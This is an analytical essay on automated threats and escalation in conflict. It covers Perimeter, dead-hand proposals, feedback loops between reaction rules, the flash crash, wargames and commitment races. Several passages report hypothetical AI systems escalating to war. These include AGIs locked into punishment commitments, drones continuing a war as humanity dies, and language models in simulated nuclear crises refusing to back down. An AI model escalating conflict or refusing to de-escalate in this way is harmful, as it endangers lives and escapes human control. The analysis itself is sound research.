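Schelling also described a different kind of threat, "the threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their article, retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber can't believably threaten to jump, since both would die, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in before that happens. This is brinkmanship, which means coercing a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

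With the payoffs from the chicken game, a threat can work even if it carries only a small risk of disaster. Suppose Arland's soldiers are occupying the disputed valley. Staying is the same gamble as standing firm in the game, so Arland should leave once the risk of disaster is above 1/11, about 9 percent. Borland therefore gains no more by threatening certain disaster than by threatening a 10 percent risk of it.

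The two threats differ a great deal when someone stays by mistake. If the soldiers' radio fails and they never receive the order to leave, the certain response brings disaster every time, while the 10 percent threat brings it one time in ten. On these numbers Borland should prefer the smaller threat, and a program could carry it out by drawing a random number before firing. Few generals would accept a defence policy that depends on chance, though, and Arland might not trust the odds. The risk also adds up if Arland keeps testing the threat. After ten separate occupations, each with a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 65 percent.

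A rival that doubts a fully automatic rule is real will treat it like a threat that might not be carried out. If Arland thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Borland's machine is real and switched on, and is sure that Borland will otherwise give way, it faces the same risk as it would from a one-in-ten threat and should leave. This supports Schwartz and Horowitz's point that a claim of automation can work without being fully believed. But this is a bad position for Borland, because if the machine is real, a mistake sets it off every time, yet it deters Arland no more than a one-in-ten threat would.

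### False triggers

The sensor in the border incident correctly reported soldiers in Borland, but sensors also report things that haven't happened. Suppose a sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of reporting a trigger falsely. The chance of no false trigger in ten years, or 3,652 days, is 0.9999^3,652, which is about 0.69. That leaves about a 31 percent chance of at least one. To bring this below 1 percent, the builders would need a sensor that gives a false report less than once in about 360,000 days.

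The probability that an alarm is genuine depends partly on how common real attacks are. If the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and the sensor never misses one but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false alarm each day, false alarms outnumber real ones by ten to one. A person who knew this would want more evidence before responding. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a computer error and didn't pass the warning up the chain of command. A pre-set rule to launch on that report would have triggered a launch regardless of his judgment.

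Builders can require two sensors to agree before the system acts. If each sensor gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days and the false alarms are unrelated, both will give one on the same day about once in 100 million days. But false alarms often have a common cause, such as a military exercise that resembles an attack and sets off both sensors. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other, the chance of a false trigger over ten years is still about 3.6 percent. Requiring agreement also makes the system miss more real attacks. If each sensor independently detects 95 percent of attacks, both will detect only about 90 percent.

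Another remedy is to keep the system switched off except in a crisis. If it runs for thirty days in ten years at the original error rate, the chance of a false trigger is 0.3 percent. However, a crisis brings more flights, troop movements and jamming, so the sensor will probably err more often. If it errs a hundred times as often, the chance rises to 26 percent.

False triggers make the threat both dangerous and less effective. Arland obeys the rule to stay safe, so it has less reason to obey if it might be shelled anyway.

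### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the closest known thing to a doomsday machine, a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), Soviet designers conceived it in the 1970s because they feared that a sudden strike would kill the country's leaders and paralyse its arsenal. American intelligence watched a test in November 1984 but did not at first recognise it, because it saw only two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart.

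The United States had the same fear, but Blair (2014) writes that successive presidents responded by giving generals and admirals authority to launch under certain conditions. Soviet leaders found this delegation unacceptable in a system built on control from the top, so they dug deep bunkers and automated part of the launch process.

Putting together the accounts in Schwartz and Horowitz, in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* and in Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, Perimeter worked roughly like this:

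1. The leadership switches the system on.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the General Staff.
4. If the link works and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without more signs of attack, the system assumes that officials are alive to give orders, and it shuts down.
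5. If the link is dead, the system gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
6. That person decides whether to retaliate.
7. If the answer is yes, command missiles climb about thirty miles and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which can launch even if their crews are dead.

The person on duty might be a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. Either could refuse to launch, so Perimeter kept a human decision at the point where a doomsday machine would act automatically. It also required two different conditions, an apparent explosion and a lost communications link, which is a sensible defence against false triggers. For instance, an earthquake could shake the ground and cut the lines, but it wouldn't produce radiation.

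Some accounts leave out the officer. Blair wrote in 1993 that the system allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. A 2009 article in Wired made the fuller description, which includes the officer, widely known. The later version seems more likely to be right because it is more detailed, but it depends heavily on the memories of former insiders.

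Perimeter was flawed as a commitment in Schelling's sense because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and an American president who had never heard of it couldn't be deterred by it. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* relays an explanation from Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, two of Wired's sources, who said that Perimeter's purpose was to restrain the Soviet side. A leader who sees an ambiguous warning may feel that he must launch at once or lose the chance. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait. Perimeter could have this effect even if the Americans didn't know about it, though both men had a reason to describe the system favorably.

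### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that the United States may need an automated nuclear response system of its own because its leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might cut it to six. They suggest that the president could decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. An artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the strike.

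They consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike and respond afterwards, which would mean accepting many American deaths. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, which they call contrary to American values. Or it could place its own fast weapons near its rivals' borders, hoping that shared danger would drive everyone to negotiate.

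They acknowledge that game-playing programs learn by playing over and over, and that nuclear war offers no such practice. They write that artificial intelligence is "no panacea" and that their main concern is shrinking decision time rather than any particular remedy. They renewed their case five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, after China had begun a rapid nuclear build-up and Russia had invaded Ukraine.

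Lowther and McGiffin stress that their system would do more than Perimeter, since it would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. That ability is also the best reason to reject the system. Perimeter waited for signs of nuclear explosions, whereas an American system meant to respond within six minutes would have to act on warning of missiles still in flight. Petrov's false alarm was such a warning, so it might have met the proposed system's conditions, although it would never have met Perimeter's.

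Short warning times are also a weaker argument for automation than they look. Six minutes is too short for a president who must respond before the missiles land, but the deadline matters much less to a country whose weapons and chain of command can survive the strike. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend making nuclear forces harder to destroy, to reduce the temptation to automate.

War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for any use of nuclear weapons. Supporters of a dead hand could claim that it meets this commitment, since a president would have approved every response beforehand. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, states have no agreed definition of the principle that would settle whether prior approval is enough.

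### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

No state has openly tried to coerce another with an automated nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested such threats with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch. In the other, Russian computers will launch automatically if their sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order.

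| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 12 points higher with automation | Higher with automation |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39 percent with or without automation | About 9 points higher with automation |

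In the first experiment, 20 percent of citizens who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. The wording may have contributed to this difference, because people read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that phrase from the second experiment, since a real system might include an override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer clear.

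Puzzlingly, the politicians became readier to back down without thinking a nuclear attack any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may have made the politicians less sure of their estimates, so that some preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians may instead have thought that a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if a machine was involved. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. Nine points in a sample of 117 is also only ten or eleven people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

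*Out of the Loop* also reports how the politicians reacted to a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised their opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the nuclear threat added another 0.18 points, so making the threat explicit had about twice the effect of automating it.

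Citizens in the first experiment also thought automation made an *accidental* Russian launch more likely, by more than 13 points, even if NATO respected the line. Taken at face value, this weakens the threat. Automation raised the expected danger of crossing the line by about 12 points and the danger of not crossing it by slightly more, so it did not increase the safety Britain would gain by obeying. Automation still made people more opposed to crossing the line, perhaps because they were reacting to the overall level of danger. The members of Parliament saw no clear difference in the risk of an accident.

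The experiments test only part of Schelling's argument. Participants read as fact that the system exists and is switched on, which a real government would have to work out. They also get a clearly stated trigger and as much time as they like. A survey can't show whether Putin would hand over such a decision, or how a cabinet would act after a week of argument with its allies. Respondents also don't face the political consequences of abandoning Estonia. Even with these advantages for the threat, between 42 and 47 percent of citizens in the first experiment supported crossing the line. The experiments are decent evidence that automation can make a threat somewhat more frightening, but weak evidence that it would win a crisis.

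### Commitment races

Schelling's driver wins only by throwing out the steering wheel before the other driver does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) applies this idea to agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to believable threats unless a reputation for yielding would hurt them too much. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms to the other.

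Each side therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, before it has thought much about the other. A side commits "first" if it does so before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. If Borland binds itself on Monday and Arland binds itself on Friday without having heard, neither has adjusted to the other and both are stuck with their commitments.

Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences, machines at least as capable as humans in every area, that each commit early on to punishing bullying severely. They take slightly different definitions of bullying from two standard theories of fair bargaining, and when they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

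A hypothetical example shows how reasonable the disagreement could be. Borland and Arland share a river with ten units of water. Each unit is worth 1 to Borland and 2 to Arland, but Arland can use only five. One standard, the Nash solution, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. It gives each side five units, worth 5 to Borland and 10 to Arland. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 10 for both. Borland then gets 6.67 units and Arland 3.33, worth 6.67 to each. If Borland has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Arland to the Nash solution, they demand 11.67 units in total when only ten exist, and each believes the other is bullying it.

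One objection is that agents clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each has its own reason to commit sooner. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a machine could do so by altering its code, and other machines might find the commitment easier to believe. A third is that any agent foolish enough to fall for this argument would fall for many others and be harmless. He hopes so, but wouldn't count on it. He described his claims as weakly held when he published them, and he isn't certain that the problem is big.

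*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 reply, argues that agents face little time pressure, because each can think for as long as it likes provided it doesn't look at the other's commitment before making its own. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) The reply also proposes penalties that grow with the size of the disagreement. If two agents each claim 51 percent of a pie, each destroys a little of the other's share, and both end up with 47 percent instead of nothing. Within days, its author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do better by yielding to any rival that committed without knowing that such agents yield, since yielding avoids a fight and can't have encouraged the commitment. But if enough agents reason this way, committing blindly becomes a winning strategy again.

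Graduated penalties are still useful despite the flaw, for simple machines as well as superintelligent ones. If Borland's rule triggered a flare after ten minutes and a shell fired into an empty field after twenty, a clash with one of Arland's rules would at least start small.

The little we know about real states doesn't much resemble a race to commit first. A state in such a race would have to tell its rival about its commitment at once, but the Soviet Union hid Perimeter. By Blair's account, Soviet leaders built the system because they feared losing the power to retaliate. They also left the final decision to an officer in a bunker, which a state trying to make its commitment irreversible would not have done.

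## How two automated sides can drive each other upward

Suppose Arland, like Borland, has automated its side of the border. Arland's system is set to fire on any gun that shells its end of the bridge. Borland's is also set to bomb the nearest Arland airfield if anyone attacks Borland's guns, and Arland's is set to launch missiles at Borland's air bases if anyone bombs Arland's airfields. The lost patrol could then lead to a missile strike before either capital knew that eleven soldiers were missing.

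This is a feedback loop, because each side's response triggers the other's next response. Borland's builders may have tested all their rules and found nothing wrong, because a patrol leads to a missile strike only when their rules interact with Arland's, which they probably couldn't see.

A loop of fixed rules stops as soon as one side's response doesn't trigger the other's. If Borland's shells had landed in an empty field on its own side of the river, Arland's guns would not have fired. But many responses vary in size, and escalation then depends largely on whether each one is larger or smaller than the act it answers.

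### Reaction rules

A reaction rule determines how hard a side hits back. In a simple version, each hostile act has a numerical severity. Borland responds with an act *a* times as severe as Arland's last one, and Arland responds with an act *b* times as severe as Borland's. If Arland opens with an act of severity 1, Borland replies with severity *a*, and Arland then replies with severity *ab*. After *n* rounds, with one reply from each side per round, the severity is (*ab*)ⁿ.

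| Borland's multiple | Arland's multiple | Product | Severity after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.32 | 16 times the opening act |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 2.6 times |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 28 percent |

The violence grows only if the product of the two sides' multiples is above 1. Neither side looks reckless when Borland's multiple is 1.2 and Arland's is 1.1, but ten rounds raise the severity 16-fold. If Borland's multiple is 0.8 instead, the dispute fades even if Arland doesn't change. One restrained side can therefore stop the escalation on its own, as long as its multiple is below 1 divided by the other side's. For Borland, that limit is about 0.91 if Arland hits back 10 percent harder each time, and 0.5 if Arland doubles every blow.

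Restraint means Borland always does less harm than it suffers. If Borland answers each of Arland's acts with one 0.8 times as large, and Arland answers each of Borland's with one 1.1 times as large, Arland's acts eventually add up to 8.3 times the opening one and Borland's to 6.7 times. But if Borland answers at 1.2 times instead, Arland's first ten acts alone add up to 47 times the opening one. Borland therefore suffers more than five times as much by hitting back harder.

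Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a game in which experts played out a future crisis in the South China Sea, with large unmanned forces on both sides. They also favoured one-sided restraint, concluding that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for unmanned craft even if China refused or broke them. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, compares this to driving carefully. A reckless driver may still hit you, but you are much less likely to crash than if you drove recklessly too.

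If observers judge resolve by whether a side hits back harder than it was hit, a reputation-seeking agent will choose a multiple above 1, and the product of two such agents' multiples is certain to be above 1. The builders of a rule-following agent set its multiple in advance and may intend it to be proportionate, but misperception can still push the product up. If each side sees the other's acts as 10 percent worse than they were and responds in exact proportion to what it sees, both multiples are really 1.1. Both sides think they are only matching each other, but the violence has grown almost sevenfold once each has responded ten times.

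The speed of replies affects how far the violence grows before anyone can step in, but not whether it grows. Suppose commanders need an hour to understand what is happening. If each round takes five minutes, multiples of 1.2 and 1.1 raise the severity 28-fold in that hour. If each round takes a day, the commanders can intervene during the first one. When the product of the multiples is below 1, faster replies end the exchange sooner. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists decision times of several hours among the things that helped the superpowers keep their Cold War proxy conflicts from becoming a direct war.

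### Tit-for-tat when players make mistakes

Even a multiple of exactly 1, where each side matches the other's last action, can prolong a conflict. The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which starts peacefully and then copies the other side's last move. Two tit-for-tat players stay at peace if neither makes a mistake, but a single mistake can start a long feud.

Suppose each side decides once a day whether to shell the other or hold its fire, and on Monday Borland fires by mistake:

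| Day | Borland | Arland |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Fires by mistake | Holds |
| Tuesday | Holds | Fires |
| Wednesday | Fires | Holds |
| Thursday | Holds | Fires |

On Tuesday, Arland copies Borland's shelling from Monday, while Borland copies Arland's quiet. They then take turns firing until one side makes another mistake. If Arland fires on Wednesday when it should have held, both sides have fired on the same day, so both will keep firing every day. If Borland's gun jams on Wednesday instead, neither side has fired, and peace returns. The next mistake is as likely to make the shelling constant as to end it.

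In the long run, each side fires on half of all days, and both hold their fire on only a quarter. Making mistakes rarer doesn't change these proportions. It lengthens both the peaceful periods and the feuds.

One remedy is generosity, or occasionally overlooking an attack. If each side makes a mistake on 1 percent of days, overlooking one attack in ten cuts the share of days on which each side fires from 50 percent to about 8 percent, and overlooking one in three cuts it to about 3 percent. But an opponent who expects to get away with some attacks has more reason to make them. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) works out how generous a player can be before a selfish opponent gains by exploiting it.

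Another remedy is contrition, in which a player that attacks by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it. Suppose Borland fires by mistake on Monday and Arland retaliates on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Borland holds its fire because it was at fault, and Arland does too because Borland held its fire on Tuesday, which ends the feud.

Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested generosity and contrition in computer tournaments with random errors. Generosity worked very well against opponents that hadn't adapted to errors. Contrition did even better against opponents that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without making the player easier to exploit.

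Contrition works only if a side knows it made a mistake. When Borland's system shells the bridge behind a lost patrol, it follows its rule correctly, so it has no mistake to be contrite about. Sensor errors cause the same problem. If Arland's sensors report a shell that never fell, Arland retaliates, and each side believes the other started it. Generosity helps in both cases because it doesn't depend on who was at fault. But an agent that seeks only reputation would have no reason to be generous if observers took each overlooked attack as a sign of weakness.

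### A $23 million book and a stock market crash

In April 2011, an Amazon seller was asking $23,698,655.93 for *The Making of a Fly*, a book about fruit flies. The biologist Michael Eisen (2011) explains how the price got so high in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his lab had gone to buy the book and found two new copies for sale, each at well over a million dollars. Eisen followed the prices for days and worked out the formulas that set them.

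Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price charged by another seller, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both formulas made some commercial sense. Profnath apparently wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own a copy and relied on its good customer ratings to attract a buyer, so its price had to cover the cost of buying the book from someone else.

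The product of the multiples is about 1.268, so the prices rose by about 27 percent a day. At that rate, a $135 book passes $23 million in about seven weeks. Profnath was in effect the restrained side, but to stop the rise it would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21 percent each day rather than 0.17 percent.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day, after somebody finally noticed, profnath cut its price to $106.23. That was enough to bring both prices back to normal, because bordeebook's formula then lowered its price to $134.97. Eisen points out that neither seller had built in a sanity check, such as a maximum price.

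The other case, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, did much more damage. A large investor used a program to sell E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of big American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for nine minutes, then sold aggressively themselves for the next three. Their selling increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

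For another minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth because few other investors wanted to buy. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but this volume came largely from computers trading with each other, so the program was responding to a misleading signal, as Borland's system did with the lost patrol. Major share indices, already down over 4 percent that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, according to the official report by the SEC and CFTC, the US securities and futures regulators.

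At 2:45:28 in the afternoon, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buying increased and prices began to recover. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. CME was praising its own safeguard, but slides from an SEC and CFTC meeting also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The selling program kept following the same rule until 2:51, by which time it was selling into a rising market. The pause therefore worked without changing that program, because it gave other traders time to respond differently.

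These cases show that automated rules can form a loop that none of their designers intended, but they are weaker evidence about war. The exchange had authority over everyone trading on it, whereas no outside body can pause two hostile armies. CME Group also called for standard procedures to cancel or reprice clearly mistaken trades, but a missile strike can't be undone. Deaths also tend to bring demands for revenge, whereas low prices attract bargain hunters.

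Other differences make runaway escalation less of a danger in war than in markets. An online seller can raise a price by 27 percent a day at no cost, but guns run out of shells and aircraft have to return for fuel. Cyberwarfare has fewer of these physical limits, so it may be closer to the market cases. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, defenders against automated cyberattacks have to let machines respond because waiting for a person would take too long.

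### Flash wars and hard-coded red lines

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares the flash crash to a possible war in his book *Army of None*. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes this "flash war" as one in which automated military systems respond to each other so quickly that the conflict escalates before people can step in. No known war has started this way, and the scenario depends on both sides giving machines the authority to fire.

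The limited evidence on whether they would do so is mixed. Keating took part in a wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution in which his team played Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan. They could switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of all their ships and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. Every group that played chose a setting that required a human order before firing and kept it however dangerous the crisis became. In the game's script, the system malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway, which brought China and the United States close to war.

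The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judged that the fully autonomous weapons planned for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from being ready, and expected senior US policymakers to limit their use because of the risk of escalation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but that the speed of machines could still make people more likely to go to war. This seems a more realistic worry than a war fought entirely by machines. A few minutes of automated shooting could kill sailors on both sides and leave their governments very little time to find out what happened.

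*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a more extreme scenario, one of its stories about how AI might kill almost everyone. Millions of drones guard the borders between hostile countries, with red lines hard-coded into their software. Leaders sometimes tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough. The rules cover little at first, but the counterattacks they trigger are too strong. When one side crosses a red line, the other side's automated response crosses a more serious one, which triggers a larger response in return. Reversing the process is technically difficult and makes leaders look weak to their own people. The clashes eventually grow into a global war that the machines continue even as the human populations die out.

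The story combines the two designs, with the leaders' concern for reputation determining how strict the rules are and the drones carrying them out. Its early steps are believable, since leaders do make shows of toughness and an excessive counterattack is a multiple above 1. It is much harder to believe that governments would keep supplying the drones, or fail to stop them, while most of their people died. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as possibilities to avoid and don't claim any is inevitable.

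### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might affect a crisis. It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. In a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*, Wong said the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed.

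The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives the main moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. It had little effect because the carrier wasn't very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, with their warships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode. China simply watched.
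3. On instructions from its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. They then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
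6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets. The fleets suffered casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next. Wong said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and made it a different game. Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring.

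RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. When a machine acts within seconds, its own side has no time to consider how the other side will see the action, or to stop it if it looks too provocative. Wong said the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation puts more weight on misunderstanding. The Americans didn't know what the lone destroyer meant, and China may have seen attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft as low-risk because nobody would die. The foundation also notes that China left many decisions to machines but had people aboard its submarine, while Japan and the United States kept people in charge and exposed mostly machines to attack. RAND considered China's combination more dangerous because its machines could act without human intervention and its crews' deaths gave it a reason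 to retaliate. The moves listed above fit the foundation's explanation better than RAND's, since none of them obviously depended on a decision made in seconds.

The game also shows a limit to one-sided restraint. Japan and the United States took the less escalatory approach for most of the game, which let China decide when to escalate, but they still sank the submarine in the end.

Players signaled resolve and commitment by changing how autonomous their systems were, which is the kind of signal Sacks recommended. But the other side may not respond, as when China only watched the exercises. The signal also changes what the weapons do, because a ship in fully autonomous mode may shoot at a stray drone before its captain can object. If both sides signal resolve this way, they create the conditions for a feedback loop when an incident is most likely. RAND also expects machines to be worse than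 people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Sacks adds that designers often program autonomous systems to decide quickly and exploit openings, so these systems may escalate where a person would prefer to leave things as they are.

All this comes from a single game in an exploratory report. With other players, China might have called off its submarines after the failed blockade, or the Americans might have spared the crewed submarine. Neither the United States nor China had deployed large autonomous forces by 2020, so there was little real experience to check the game against. RAND also didn't have a matching game with slower machines, which would have helped separate the effect of speed from that of the players' choices.

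Later researchers have tried to make that kind of comparison. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes 2023 crisis games that the institute's Futures Lab designed as a randomised trial. The players were experienced national security professionals, and the experiment varied how much they knew about a rival's use of AI. RAND's game had no such comparison, so it can show one way that autonomous forces might escalate a crisis, but not how often they would.

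## Why an automated system may fail to reverse course

Either side can end an automated exchange by backing down, but "backing down" covers at least four different acts. After its system has shelled the bridge, Borland could:

- pause, holding its fire for six hours while the guns stay loaded and aimed
- step down, moving the guns out of range while still claiming the disputed valley
- concede, letting Arland have part of the valley
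- cancel the rule, so that the next patrol to cross meets no automatic response

An automated system that can pause may not be able to concede or cancel. A timer can automate a pause, but the system resumes firing when the time runs out if the rule's condition still holds. Conceding territory usually requires a government, because a weapon can stop defending a valley but can't sign an agreement to give it up. Cancelling may be impossible even for the government that owns the weapon.

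Leys imagines a war in the South China Sea in which the United States sends out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite network. Two weeks later both governments agree to a ceasefire brokered by the United Nations, but one of the submersibles, out of contact, sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they can't recall the submersibles until they restore the satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

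### Rules with no way down

A rule of the form "if X happens, do Y" doesn't specify what to do when X ends or when Y makes things worse. Suppose Borland's rule repeats its response every ten minutes for as long as the soldiers remain. The shells land on the bridge, which is their only way home, so the soldiers stay in Borland and trigger more shelling. Even if they lay down and waved a white shirt to surrender, the range-finder would give the same reading and the shelling would continue.

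Designers can include conditions for stopping in a system's rules. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system, shut itself down if the General Staff was still in contact and no more signs of attack appeared. Borland could program its guns to stop once a group turns back towards the border, and have the whole rule expire after 48 hours unless an officer renews it. An expiry date works even when a weapon is out of contact. If the submersibles' orders had expired after ten days, the cruiser would have survived. But the submersibles would have been useless from the eleventh day of the war, which gives a navy a reason to refuse such a limit.

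A rule for stopping is harder to write than a rule for starting, because an enemy can fake a retreat. Soldiers who pull back 200 metres may be going home or regrouping. Designers who worry about this will require stronger evidence for the system to stop than for it to start.

### Accidents and excuses

The decision to step down often depends on why an event happened, which a sensor doesn't measure. In another of Leys' scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several politicians in Turkish airspace. Russia says its autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey wants its NATO ally, the United States, to take military action. Whether or not it is true, the claim of an accident gives American leaders a respectable reason to ask for inspections instead.

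The excuse works only if someone can accept it. If Turkey had a rule to strike any battery that shot down one of its aircraft, the strike would probably be over before Russia finished explaining. Builders could add an input for excuses, such as an agreed radio signal that means "this crossing is a mistake" and delays the response by twenty minutes. But Arland could also send that signal at the start of a real invasion, so Borland could safely allow only a short delay.

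People won't always know what happened. Leys describes a first clash in which an American drone and a Chinese air-defence system destroy each other, along with the logs that might have explained their actions. Leaders may still hold the other side responsible for its machines and retaliate to protect their credibility.

### The dollar auction

A reputation-seeking agent may never concede even when it has the option, as happened with the language models in Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises. Its score falls whenever it yields, so at every stage of a dispute, going one step further can look better than stopping. In the dollar auction, a party game invented by the economist Martin Shubik, similar reasoning can lead people to bid more than a dollar for a dollar, because the second-highest bidder also has to pay.

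*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) presents a paradox of escalation in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. Each row below shows the choice facing the bidder who is behind. The first two rows use figures from Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), and the third continues the pattern.

| Own bid | Rival's bid | Result of quitting | Result of raising, if the rival then quits |
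|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.25 | Loses $0.20 | Bids $0.30 and gains $0.70 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | Loses $0.95 | Bids $1.05 and loses $0.05 |
| $1.95 | $2.00 | Loses $1.95 | Bids $2.05 and loses $1.05 |

Each raise adds 10 cents to what the bidder owes and might win a dollar. A bidder who looks only one step ahead should therefore raise whenever the rival has more than a 10 percent chance of quitting. This holds at $5 as well as at 20 cents, because the earlier bids are lost either way. If the bidder also loses a dollar's worth of reputation by quitting, a chance above 5 percent is enough. Shubik wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon.

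Bidders who think further ahead can avoid this. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, argues that the game is "not innately a trap". If both bidders have $2.50, the first should open with 60 cents and the second should stay silent. This follows from working backwards from $2.50, a bid nobody can top. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 can jump to $2.50 for another 95 cents and win a dollar, so there is no point in challenging a bid of $1.55. There is also no point in challenging a bid of 60 cents, because that bidder can jump to $1.55 for another 95 cents.

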